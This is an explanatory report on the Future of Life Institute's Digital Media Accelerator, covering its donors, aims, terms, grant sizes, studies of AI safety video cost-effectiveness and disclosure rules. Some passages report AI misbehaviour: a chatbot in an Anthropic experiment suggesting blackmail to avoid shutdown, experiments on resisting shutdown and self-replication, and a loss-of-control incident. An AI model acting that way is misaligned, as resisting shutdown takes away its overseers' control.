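# The Future of Life Institute's Digital Media Accelerator: launch, aims and application terms

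## What is the Digital Media Accelerator, and why did FLI start it?

The Digital Media Accelerator is a grant programme for people who make online content about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit, runs and funds it. Creators, meaning people or small teams with their own online audience, propose a project such as a video series or a newsletter, and FLI funds the ones it selects. FLI's public terms describe only grants, without the shared course or fixed intake of a start-up accelerator. The programme opened in March 2025 and was still taking applications in December 2026.

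### FLI and its money

Five people founded FLI in 2014, including the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn. Its stated purpose is to reduce the risk of global catastrophe, particularly from nuclear war and future AI. Many people first heard of it in March 2023, when it published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments for at least six months. FLI lobbies governments, makes grants and runs public campaigns. It lists a national advertising campaign for AI regulation in the US among its recent projects.

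Elon Musk funded FLI's first academic grants shortly after its founding. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who made an unconditional gift in 2021. Ergin, in *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Concerns Over FLI's Shift In Strategy*, puts that gift at $500 million, and part of it serves as an endowment. FLI says on its *Finances* page that it takes no money from governments, Big Tech or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. If FLI keeps to that policy, a creator who accepts a grant is not indirectly taking an AI company's money. However, Tallinn, who sits on FLI's board and has donated to it in the past, was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic.

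FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, up from about $17 million in 2024, according to unaudited figures on an earlier version of its *Finances* page. Over the same period, its spending on media and outreach rose from just under $2 million to $5.8 million. FLI's audited *Financial Statements* show that nearly all of its 2025 income, $45.2 million, came from the Lightcone Foundation, a non-profit whose board includes FLI's executive director. The accounts do not give the origin of Lightcone's money. However, FLI states that funds functioning as an endowment covered the year's shortfall, and its own balance sheet came to only $5.7 million, so Lightcone may well hold the endowment. If so, Buterin's gift is probably the source of most of what FLI now spends, though this is an inference from the figures.

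In March 2026, Buterin wrote that his donation to FLI did not mean he endorsed all its policy positions, as EtherWorld reported in *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*. According to Ergin, he disagrees with FLI's turn towards political action and regulation, and would put more effort into open-source defensive technology. FLI says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions.

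### The launch and the reasoning behind it

FLI launched the Digital Media Accelerator in March 2025. It announced the programme in its newsletter of 31 March, *Recommendations for the AI Action Plan*, with the words "We've just launched our Digital Media Accelerator". The previous issue, *Meet PERCEY*, dated 5 March in FLI's newsletter archive, covers other publicity work but doesn't mention the accelerator, and no earlier public mention has been found.

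FLI gives its reasons in two paragraphs on the *Digital Media Accelerator* page. Their wording was the same in December 2026 as in a copy of the page from 23 April 2025.

FLI's case for the accelerator starts from its view that AI companies are racing to build ever more powerful systems, including AGI, with no way to control the result. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by FLI's executive director, Aguirre, makes this argument more fully, and FLI promoted it in the same newsletter as the accelerator. Aguirre finds "human-level AI" too vague as a definition of AGI because it doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. He defines AGI as the combination of three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth across tasks) and intelligence (competence at mental work). Plenty of existing software has one or two of these. A chess program is superhuman at a single task,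 and a chatbot that needs constant supervision is general but not autonomous. Full AGI in Aguirre's sense has all three at or above the level of the best humans.

His doubts about control come from how developers build these systems. Instead of writing rules for the program to follow, they adjust an enormous set of numbers until the system scores well on a training task, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will do in a new situation. Aguirre argues that if such a system also had its own goals and was faster and better at reasoning than people, no one could meaningfully be in charge of it. This is usually called loss of control, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as scenarios where advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The last condition excludes a system that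 misbehaves until someone switches it off.

FLI also argues that there is still time to change course. It favours Tool AI instead, meaning controllable systems "intentionally built to empower humans rather than replace us". Aguirre says a tool can be extremely capable as long as it does not combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He expects such tools to bring large benefits in medicine, science and other fields. To steer development towards them, he wants governments to measure and cap the computing power used for AI, make developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable for harm, and regulate in tiers according to risk.

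Governments would need a reason to do all that. "The key missing ingredient is political and social will", Aguirre writes, and he expects that will to come, if it comes in time, from many people realising what AI development implies. FLI similarly claims on the accelerator page that public awareness and understanding remain limited. FLI does not present the accelerator there as a way to promote the essay, but the April 2025 version of the page lists *Keep the Future Human* as a related project, and FLI later offered more than $100,000 in prizes for digital media that engaged with the essay's ideas.

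FLI thinks creators can explain difficult subjects, such as misaligned goals (an AI system pursuing something other than what its makers intended) or the concentration of power in large technology companies, in ways their audiences can understand and relate to. Figures from ControlAI, a British non-profit that sponsors videos on similar themes, suggest that working with creators can at least reach more people. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 Washington Post article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. View counts don't measure whether viewers came away better informed.

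### From single commissions to an open call

FLI had paid for popular media long before 2025. Its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) lists MinutePhysics videos about superintelligence and nuclear war, MinuteEarth videos about ozone destruction and nuclear winter, and two Slaughterbots films, which dramatise the danger of autonomous weapons. MinutePhysics and MinuteEarth are YouTube science channels with their own followings, so FLI was already reaching people through established creators' audiences. It also considered proposals from media organisations. These were individual projects. The accelerator instead invited creators to apply at any time, and it gave particular weight to those who would keep covering AI safety in their regular output.

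An invitation of this kind attracts applicants FLI does not know, and it had already had trouble with one such applicant. In 2022 FLI told a foundation linked to the Swedish newspaper Nya Dagbladet that it intended to fund a media project. Further checks revealed the newspaper's extremism, which FLI had missed, and FLI rejected the proposal that November without having paid anything. It promised to gather more information about unfamiliar organisations in future.

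The accelerator was also part of a broader change among people who worry about AI catastrophe. According to the Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade on non-profits and grants that tried to convince elite institutions of the danger. Paying for social media videos was a departure from that approach.

### Disputes over the premise

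The claim that public awareness is limited has become less accurate since FLI first made it. In September 2026, a post on AI risk by Jacob Coxon passed 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). A nearly identical post by Jan Leike in May 2024, on resigning from OpenAI, had drawn 6.1 million. Team Human says its campaign for an international slowdown, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, is led by creators with more than 300 million subscribers.

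However, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found some months before Coxon's post that the public ranked existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. This makes FLI's premise more plausible if it means that few people treat the warnings as pressing, though it still looks doubtful if it means that few have come across them.

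FLI says on the page that leading experts agree the whole world should treat the chance of AI wiping out humanity as a priority. Its wording echoes a one-sentence statement from May 2023, which placed that risk "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Several hundred researchers and developers signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But the Post reported in April 2026 that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the entire species. According to the Post, these experts think the forecasts overestimate existing technology and underestimate the complexity of the real world. Safety groups reply that the pace of AI development should make people more receptive to their predictions, and some fear that the time to act is running out.

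These two positions can be compatible, since a researcher can think extinction unlikely, or a long way off, and still want governments to work on preventing it, much as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. Quite a few researchers seem to hold such a view. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports similar medians for other wordings of the question, with one reaching 10%.

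Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. The sample was small and the response rate was about 10%, but the survey is useful for seeing where experts disagree. Field found two clusters of experts. One regards AI as a controllable tool, expects future systems to have no goals of their own, and thinks people can always turn them off. The other expects advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

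The experts who knew least about AI safety concepts were also the least concerned. This is consistent with FLI's theory that understanding leads to concern, but the causation could equally run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature.

Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation. The 3% is weak evidence that researchers dismiss existential risk, because the question asked only about their greatest worry. About 5% of answers concerned poor public understanding of AI, but the sample answer that Karanam prints fits poorly with FLI's case for public education. It complains that people fail to recognise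 that current AI "is not intelligent", so that respondent would want videos with a different message.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that other critics think a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts society from harms AI already causes in discrimination, privacy and labour rights. This objection applies only partly to the accelerator, because FLI also invites content on jobs and corporate power, although the risk it names when making its case is extinction.

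FLI can point to evidence that has accumulated since the launch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites recent experiments on autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown, and describes credible fears among scientists that some AI systems may soon become something like an invasive species in cyberspace. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10% if governments and companies continue as they are.

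This is a serious warning, but "catastrophic" in that study starts at, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of human extinction. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. The least detailed part of the argument is how loss of control would lead to extinction. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), researchers had described the routes from loss of control to catastrophe only in broad terms. Those who take the possibility seriously compare it to the effect of human control of the environment on other species. As a counterexample, the report notes that computer viruses have long been able to spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse.

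## What does it fund, who can apply, and how?

On the accelerator page, FLI gives six examples of content it may be interested in funding:

- a series of YouTube videos explaining AI safety topics
- a channel for daily AI news, such as a TikTok account
- a newsletter, on Substack or elsewhere, that explains new AI safety research papers
- a short series on what advanced AGI would do to jobs, made by an existing account with a different focus, such as education
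- more coverage of AI risk on an existing channel about technology news
- a podcast series for general listeners on progress towards AGI and its implications

All six would explain AI to people who don't work on it, and all involve publishing more than once. None is original research or a campaign asking viewers to sign or vote for something. Two of them, the daily news channel and the podcast, needn't be mainly about risk. Much of the daily news, for example, would presumably be about new products and company announcements.

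These are only examples, so other formats may qualify. A single video might qualify, for example, because FLI says elsewhere on the page that it wants "impactful pieces of content", and it commissioned one-off films before the accelerator existed.

The examples differ most in whether the creator already has an audience. The jobs series and the technology channel both assume one, while the other four could start from nothing. An existing audience is attractive to FLI because followers of an education channel might not otherwise come across the AI series, whereas people who subscribe to a new AI safety channel probably care about the subject already. However, those followers may also skip the series, since they subscribed for something else.

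### Who can apply

FLI says it is keen to support creators who already have a following and want to raise awareness of AI safety and risk, as well as those with compelling ideas for bringing the subject to new audiences. It is "especially eager" to support creators who would discuss AI safety regularly as part of their usual output.

The layout doesn't make clear whether applicants must meet all of these, and other organisations advertising the programme have read them differently. *Future of Life Institute Digital Media Accelerator 2026* (Ogar, 2026), a notice on the grants and scholarships site Opportunity Desk, lists them under "Eligibility". But a November 2025 listing on the main website of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, describes the programme as supporting creators with a following "or those with compelling ideas".

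The second reading fits FLI's wording better, because "keen" and "especially eager" describe preferences. A newly opened TikTok account would also match one of FLI's examples, and it could not have a following yet. The only requirement FLI states is that successful applicants disclose its support. Still, a preference can decide the outcome when there are many applicants, and FLI doesn't say how it weighs a large audience against a good idea.

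FLI doesn't require a minimum number of subscribers or a qualification in AI, so newcomers can apply, but someone with neither an audience nor earlier work to show would have to rely entirely on their idea.

The page doesn't define "creator" either. The word suggests individuals and small teams, but the page doesn't exclude companies, charities or media organisations.

FLI also names no required language and excludes no country. The effective altruism listing and one on the movement's New Zealand site both give the location as "Remote, Global", and Opportunity Desk files its notice under Africa. These sites don't decide who gets a grant, so their descriptions are weaker evidence than a statement from FLI would be. A creator working in Swahili, for example, could ask FLI before applying whether it can assess content in that language.

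### The application process

In April 2025, FLI accepted applications on a rolling basis, with no fixed deadline. Applicants filled in an online form, which FLI expected to take about 30 minutes. They could save their progress, and FLI suggested preparing answers elsewhere and pasting them in.

FLI had also warned by 23 April, little more than three weeks after the newsletter that announced the programme, that it could not give detailed feedback on every application because of the volume it received. This suggests that either interest was high from the start or FLI expected it to be.

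By December 2026 FLI had an applicant portal, where creators can see their previous applications and any follow-up. FLI invites them to it when they first apply. The portal suggests that FLI expects some people to apply more than once, although FLI doesn't say whether a rejected applicant can resubmit the same project.

FLI also now says that reviews are taking longer than normal and that it will give a decision as soon as possible, but it doesn't say how long a normal or current review takes. The page no longer includes the warning about feedback, but it doesn't promise feedback either, so the removal is only weak evidence that applicants will get any.

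The page also no longer includes the sentence about rolling applications, which was already missing from a copy dated 22 November. Yet Ogar's notice, dated 20 July 2026, gave the deadline as "On Rolling Basis", and the New Zealand listing had similar wording in April. Either FLI removed the sentence after July or these sites were using an older version of the page.

The practical difference is small for now, because the page lists no closing date and still has a section for the application form. But FLI no longer says there that it takes applications continuously, so it could begin judging them in batches or temporarily close the programme without contradicting the page.

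### The priorities added in September 2026

In September 2026, FLI added three topics that it is prioritising:

- the AI industry's "ongoing race-to-replace", and how to move towards "a more pro-human path"
- emerging risks, escalating harms and concerning incidents that result from advanced AI systems
- the potential for people to lose control of advanced AI, what that could look like and what it would mean

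FLI doesn't say it will reject other subjects, and the six examples remain on the page, though some fit the new topics more easily than others. A series on jobs matches the first topic, and a daily news channel could concentrate on the second. A newsletter about research papers would fit best if it chose papers on questions such as whether AI systems resist shutdown.

The first topic uses language that matches FLI's campaigns earlier in the year. In January 2026, a coalition met in New Orleans to settle the text of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). FLI's preamble describes two possible futures. In the "race to replace", AI replaces people as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decision-making roles. On the "better path", people keep control of trustworthy AI tools that add to what they can do. The "better path" is close to what FLI has long called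 Tool AI, but is worded in a way that needs less explanation.

The Declaration then sets out 33 principles. They include a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Others call for off-switches on powerful systems, safety tests for chatbots before release, and criminal penalties for executives in some cases of serious harm. When FLI published the Declaration in March, Aguirre called the pro-human movement "an immune response to Silicon Valley's reckless race-to-replace humans", according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). The accelerator page also uses the phrase "race-to-replace".

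Protect What's Human, FLI's advertising campaign for AI regulation, began in February. Hardin (2026) reports in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that it has a budget of up to $8 million and starts in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Aguirre said at the launch that the campaign "isn't anti-tech, it's pro-human". The advertisements praise people who work with their hands and argue that a machine can't take pride in a hard day's work.

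Later in the year, the Pro-Human Assembly brought more than 650 leaders and advocates to Washington, DC, for one day, according to FLI's *Communications* page. The page lists the accelerator alongside all three of these projects. FLI devoted its 1 October newsletter to the Assembly, so the event probably took place in September, the month the new priorities appeared. FLI was still using the "pro-human" label in November, when Kleinman (2026), in *Statement*, responded to the US Senate elections by announcing that the pro-human movement was winning.

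So FLI probably wants some of the content it funds to support its campaigns' arguments. But it doesn't ask applicants to endorse the Declaration, and other groups use the same language. The campaigning organisation Ekō runs a petition for the Declaration called *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), and Aguirre also co-founded the separate Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations. A video about the "race to replace" may therefore have no connection with the accelerator.

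FLI had some evidence that the message appeals to voters. For *New Poll* (2026), it showed 1,004 likely US voters pairs of opposing statements about AI and concluded that they overwhelmingly preferred a "pro-human" future to a race focused on replacing people. This result is unsurprising, since few people would choose to be replaced. The poll is better evidence that the slogan is popular than that voters agree on what to do about AI.

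The new wording probably makes the programme easier to approach for creators who don't normally cover AI. The three topics don't mention AGI, Tool AI or extinction, which all appear in the older text above them. A parenting channel could propose videos on children's attachment to chatbots, a subject that the Declaration covers and that would fall under "escalating harms". The Declaration's supporters include trade unions, evangelical leaders and a conservative think tank, and The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that such allies don't necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears.

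However, the first topic's reference to an "ongoing race-to-replace" also rests on the disputed claim that AI companies are trying to replace people. A creator who thinks the companies are mostly building assistants, and that some jobs will disappear as a side effect, would have trouble making that video sincerely. For the other two topics, a creator can report on an incident or explain how loss of control might happen without taking a view on what the companies intend.

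Events may also have influenced the choice of those two topics. FLI's August 2026 newsletter, titled "The most urgent warning shot yet", covered a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI a month before FLI asked for content on concerning incidents and loss of control.

### An invented example

Suppose a former careers adviser runs a YouTube channel with 8,000 subscribers, mostly teenagers deciding what to study, and their parents. She wants to make four videos about which jobs AGI might change or eliminate.

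Her format is almost exactly FLI's fourth example, a short series on jobs from an account with another focus. The subject also suits FLI. Its *Communications* page features videos it made itself or with other creators, including one from May 2026 called "Why the job market is collapsing".

Her following of 8,000 is modest, and FLI might decide it is too small, but no published rule excludes her. Her case is stronger on reaching new audiences, because teenagers looking for careers advice are unlikely to be reading about AI safety already. FLI also wants creators who can explain complex issues in ways their audiences can relate to, and she could point to an earlier video on a difficult subject, such as how student loans work, as evidence that she can.

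The weak point is regular coverage. She plans to return to her usual topics after four videos, so she isn't the kind of creator FLI is most eager to support. She could easily change this by adding a short monthly segment on AI and work after the series ends.

The first September priority fits her plan best, but four videos on vanishing jobs would describe the problem without the "pro-human path". She could use the last one to look at tools that help nurses or teachers do their work without taking it over. The second topic would suit an episode on people who have already lost work to AI. Loss of control has little to do with choosing a degree, so she would do better to leave it out.

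If she gets the grant, she will have to tell her viewers about it. Her audience is largest in the summer, when school leavers make their choices, but FLI gives no date by which it will decide, so an application in May might well be too late for that year's videos.

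## How large are the grants, and what have they paid for?

FLI doesn't give a minimum, maximum or typical grant size on the accelerator page. The best available figures come from a Washington Post report that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished in April 2026. FLI's application form at the time listed a planned budget of $100,000 a month, and Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, said the accelerator had funded 30 projects since its launch.

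At $100,000 a month, FLI would have spent $1.25 million in the roughly twelve and a half months between the launch and the report. That would make the average grant for the 30 projects roughly $40,000.

The estimate assumes that FLI had this budget from the start and spent all of it, and neither is certain. New programmes often take a few months to choose their first projects. If FLI had spent only half the money by April, the average would be about $21,000. Individual grants could also vary widely in size. Twenty-five grants of $20,000 and five of $150,000 would give the same total.

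A full year at the planned rate would cost $1.2 million. That is about a fifth of what FLI spent on media and outreach in 2025, though FLI may record these grants under another heading. FLI didn't mention money when it updated the page in September, so the budget may have changed since April.

The grant-listing site Granted AI gives a typical range of $5,000 to $50,000 per project, but this is a guess based on "comparable AI safety media programs", not a figure from FLI, so some grants may be larger than $50,000.

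### Who has received money

Petr Lebedev is the only recipient found so far who states both the programme and the sum. A physicist who used to work for the science channel Veritasium, he runs SciencePetr, a YouTube channel about AI safety. In a 2026 appeal for more funding on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, he lists "35k from FLI via the Digital Media Incubator". He presumably means the accelerator, since FLI lists no incubator among its outreach projects, and the sum is presumably in dollars. It is close to the estimated average, but one grant can't confirm an average across 30 grants.

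Lebedev's channel had about 40,000 subscribers within a few months of starting. He has made videos on subjects such as cognitive offloading (leaving mental work to machines) and the benchmarks developers use to measure AI progress. He thinks people are having to form opinions about loss of control before they know what a neural network is, so he wants to explain the basics first. He doesn't say which videos FLI's money paid for.

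The grant probably covers only a small part of his costs. He plans to make 12 to 18 videos a year, so $35,000 would cover a year's videos at $2,000 to $3,000 each. He wants to work on the channel full time, pays editors and animators, and hopes to hire a writer. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, is paying him 120k for three videos to promote its courses, or 40k each. That price also buys publicity, so it doesn't show what a video costs to make.

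Lebedev thinks that if the channel fails, it will most likely be because YouTube won't recommend his videos to non-subscribers. He also worries that chasing views would make the channel less serious, and says donations help him resist that pressure.

Other evidence is less specific. A reader commenting on Abramovitch and Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), a study of AI safety channels, describes the animation channel Siliconversations as funded by FLI but doesn't name the programme. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week residential course for creators in San Francisco, took 11 people from more than 150 applicants in early 2026. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, its organisers' account, reports that 60% of them (six or seven people) later received funding or contracts from FLI, ControlAI, BlueDot, the Seismic Foundation and others. It doesn't specify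 how many FLI paid or through which programme. Another creator on Manifund lists the accelerator among several funders they have applied to, which doesn't show that they received a grant.

FLI doesn't name any recipients on the accelerator page. Its *2025 Grants* page covers only "some of the institutional grants" from that year, so payments to individual creators could be missing from it.

### FLI's other media grants and prizes

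FLI does publish the size of some larger media grants. Its *AI Narrative Project* (2026) entry, dated 12 May, lists a recommended grant of $250,000 for work led by Romain Vakilitabar to encourage storytellers to cover AI safety in the mass media. The project has three collaborating organisations, and the sum is about six times the estimated average accelerator grant.

FLI has also run creative contests. The one for *Keep the Future Human* offered more than $100,000 in prizes, about as much as the accelerator planned to spend in a month. An earlier contest on superintelligence offered five prizes of $10,000. Contest entrants make the work first, and only the winners receive anything. Accelerator applicants can propose work they haven't made yet, which should suit people who can't afford to risk months of unpaid effort. FLI doesn't say on the accelerator page whether it pays in advance or in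 stages.

### What the money might buy

No public evaluation of the accelerator has turned up, and FLI doesn't report audience figures on the program's page. The closest substitute is Abramovitch and Chen's study of AI safety channels on YouTube and a few related outlets. Chen works at Manifund, which has funded such videos, and Abramovitch helps choose its grants, so both had a practical interest in the results.

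Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, the September 2025 newsletter version, proposes a unit called the quality-adjusted viewer-minute. It starts with the time people spend watching:

viewer-minutes = views × length of video × share of the video watched

He then multiplies the result by three weights. The first is for the audience, with 1 for a random person from the world's population and higher numbers for people with more influence or resources. The second is for fidelity, meaning how well the video conveys an important message compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. The third is for how closely the message matches what the funder wants to say, from −1 for the exact opposite to 1 for a perfect match. Finally, he divides by the cost to get a score per dollar.

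Suppose a 12-minute video costs $20,000 and gets 100,000 views, and the average viewer watches a third of it. That makes 400,000 viewer-minutes, or 20 per dollar. Multiplying by weights of 4 for audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 0.75 for the message raises the score to 30.

Abramovitch collected view counts and video lengths with a script, and assumed people watched 33% of each video unless the creator sent him better data. He counted the creators' unpaid time as a cost and subtracted advertising and sponsorship income. By his estimates, good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes and channels that earned money did best, ahead of long podcasts and very short videos.

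For comparison, he calculated that paying YouTube to promote an existing video would buy about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar, and a Super Bowl advertisement about the same. The channels scored higher, but their scores include the quality weights, while the 8 minutes are unweighted. Giving the Super Bowl's mostly American audience a weight of 3 raises its score to 24, still far below the channels' scores. Neither advertising figure includes the cost of making the video.

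The channel AI in Context spent about $126,000 on a single video, including staff time. Chen put the usual cost of a video at other channels at $10,000 to $20,000, so a $40,000 grant from the accelerator might pay for two to four ordinary videos but only about a third of the AI in Context video. AI in Context still scored well, which surprised Chen, who might have expected many cheap videos to be the better investment.

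Mox, a San Francisco venue, cited one such estimate, about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar, in its fundraising pitch for a creator fellowship and called this "remarkable efficiency".

### Objections to the study

In the comments on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, several creators disputed their numbers. Michael Trazzi, who posts AI safety clips on TikTok, recalculated his score as 389 per dollar instead of the published 18. He argued that the study greatly underestimated how long people watched and wrongly counted the weeks he had worked before receiving a grant as a cost. Abramovitch reasonably defended counting those weeks, because otherwise creators could look efficient simply by not paying themselves. Even at Abramovitch's preferred cost, Trazzi's data gives about 160 viewer-minutes per dollar before weighting.

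Miles objected too. The study put his costs at $1 million over ten years, while he thought he had received about $300,000 in grants. It also left out his videos for the computer science channel Computerphile, which had more watch time than his own channel. He calculated that the study had underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12. Part of that gap comes from how the study treated unpaid time, but it should have counted the Computerphile videos.

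Trazzi also pointed out that the study credited FLI's own podcast with 17 million views, the total for FLI's whole YouTube channel, when the podcast had about 1 million. Most of the rest came from three films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. Abramovitch agreed that this estimate had a wide margin of error.

Better data can fix errors like these, but the choice of unit is harder to settle. When one commenter ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217, against 36 for AI in Context and 7 for Miles. Abramovitch prefers minutes because he doubts that anyone acts on a video shorter than a minute. Others replied that the first minute someone spends on a subject matters more than the hundredth, and that a short clip can lead TikTok to show them more on the same theme. One of FLI's examples for the accelerator is a TikTok account for daily AI news,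 which could look like excellent or poor value depending on the unit.

The audience weights also fit the accelerator badly. Abramovitch gave Miles's viewers a weight of 12, against 4 for the animation channel Rational Animations, partly because nearly everyone he asked named Miles first. He asked about 50 people, mostly at Mox and a local social event, and acknowledged that this favoured San Francisco and the AI safety community. A high weight for technical viewers makes sense for a funder who wants to recruit researchers, but FLI says it wants to reach new audiences, so it might reasonably give more weight to viewers who have never heard of Miles.

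Abramovitch notes that he measured average results, whereas a funder needs to know what the next dollar would achieve. An established creator might have made the same video without a grant, in which case FLI's money bought much less than the view count suggests. One commenter added that judging this kind of work as a whole requires counting the channels that failed. This matters for a programme open to newcomers, because some of the channels it backs will probably never find an audience.

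### Views and understanding

ControlAI's paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, roughly 200 times as many as all the videos on its own channel, which shows how much reach a creator can add. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that an episode of the popular science channel SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. Without the prices of these videos, nobody can work out the reach per dollar. Many of the viewers would have watched whatever the creator posted that week.

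Views can also rise without viewers learning any more, because a new title can attract a larger audience without making the explanation any clearer. Drew Spartz, who runs the AI safety channel Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid shutdown. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views.

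Videos with high view counts may not be about AI. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a month-long creator bootcamp in July 2026, separate from FLI's programme. The organisers let participants post about anything, and one hoped to get more views per dollar than advertising would. The most viewed video in the bootcamp's feed was a joke about a friend texting an ex-boyfriend. Another, with more than 6 million views, corrected false claims about how much water data centres use, which is useful but has little to do with losing control of AI.

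One commenter on the YouTube study compared measuring viewer-minutes to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Viewer-minutes are still useful, because a video has to be watched to have an effect, but a funder also needs to know what that effect is.

Trazzi reports that a Siliconversations video urging viewers to email their political representatives led to 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or about one for every 40 views. He thinks it worked because the whole video was about sending the email, whereas other creators leave a link in the description. The emails are evidence that viewers acted, though people can send one without understanding the subject well.

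In a Manifund proposal to advise established YouTubers, the AI safety organisation CeSIA planned to compare technical messages with social ones, and long videos with short explainers. A funder could use such tests to learn which kinds of video work best, provided the tests measure more than views.

Surveys are a much better measure of what FLI says it wants than view counts are. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which has mostly worked through newspapers and magazines, says in the same comments that the group surveyed people about its articles and some YouTube videos. On average, 22% changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk, and the change lasted. But these surveys measured agreement, and a video can persuade people while explaining very little. To measure understanding, FLI would also need to ask viewers factual questions before and after watching, such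 as what researchers mean by loss of control.

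## Must creators disclose the money, and who controls what they say?

FLI says on the accelerator page that it requires "all creators" to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform". It doesn't say there who has the final word on the content.

### When the disclosure rule appeared

FLI's April 2025 version of the page has no disclosure rule, but its version of 22 November 2026 does. Copies on other websites may help narrow down when FLI added the rule. The New Zealand effective altruism site, as it stood on 6 April 2026, reproduced FLI's text up to and including the line with a contact address. The rule now comes directly before that line, but the New Zealand copy doesn't include it. Ogar's notice of 20 July doesn't include it either, though this is weaker evidence because he also left out the contact line.

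FLI therefore most likely added the rule in 2026, perhaps with the September priorities. It may have done so earlier, since either site could have been using an old copy.

Creators who received grants before then may still have had to disclose them, because a grant agreement can contain conditions that the public page doesn't mention. Applicants can now read about the requirement before they apply.

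### What the rule leaves open

FLI doesn't prescribe wording for the disclosure. "Supported by the Future of Life Institute" and "the Future of Life Institute paid for this series" would both seem to comply, although the second is more informative. The page doesn't require creators to reveal the amount.

The page also doesn't say where the disclosure should go or how long the duty lasts. In a funded series of four videos, each one presumably needs a disclosure. It is less clear whether short clips cut from a funded podcast need one, or videos posted a year after FLI's funding to grow a channel runs out. FLI doesn't say what it would do about a breach. It could ask for a correction, withhold any remaining payments or reject the creator's next application.

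"Appropriate for their platform" may refer partly to platforms' own disclosure tools. According to Terms.Law's *Sponsorships, Affiliates & AI* (2025), a lawyer's guide for creators, YouTube requires creators to tick a box if a video includes product placements, sponsorships or endorsements, and then shows a notice at the start of the video. TikTok has a similar setting for posts that promote a brand, product or service. These tools are for advertising, so a creator with a grant to explain AI safety research might be unsure whether to use them. The writer of an email newsletter may have no such tool and would have to add a sentence to each issue.

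### Does US advertising law apply?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has a much more detailed standard. Its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), usually called the Endorsement Guides, explain how it interprets the legal ban on deceptive practices. The Guides aren't law themselves, but the FTC can act against conduct inconsistent with them if it believes the conduct violates that ban.

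Endorsers must disclose a "material connection" to the seller of an advertised product if a significant minority of the audience doesn't understand or expect it. A connection is material if it might affect how much weight the audience gives the endorsement. A payment can count even if the advertiser doesn't ask for an endorsement in return. The disclosure must tell people enough to judge how much the connection matters, but it doesn't need to include every detail.

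The disclosure must also be difficult to miss, easy to understand and, on social media, unavoidable. Naming a sponsor only on a profile page or behind a "more" link does not meet this standard. A platform's own disclosure tool can also be inadequate, and the FTC gives the example of one that shows small white text against a light background for five seconds.

Another of the FTC's examples resembles an accelerator grant. A drug company chooses the general subject of a study and pays a substantial share of the cost, while an outside organisation designs and carries out the research. If the company advertises the findings, it should disclose that it helped pay for the research, even though it didn't control the work. By the same reasoning, viewers may want to know about FLI's money even if the creator wrote every word.

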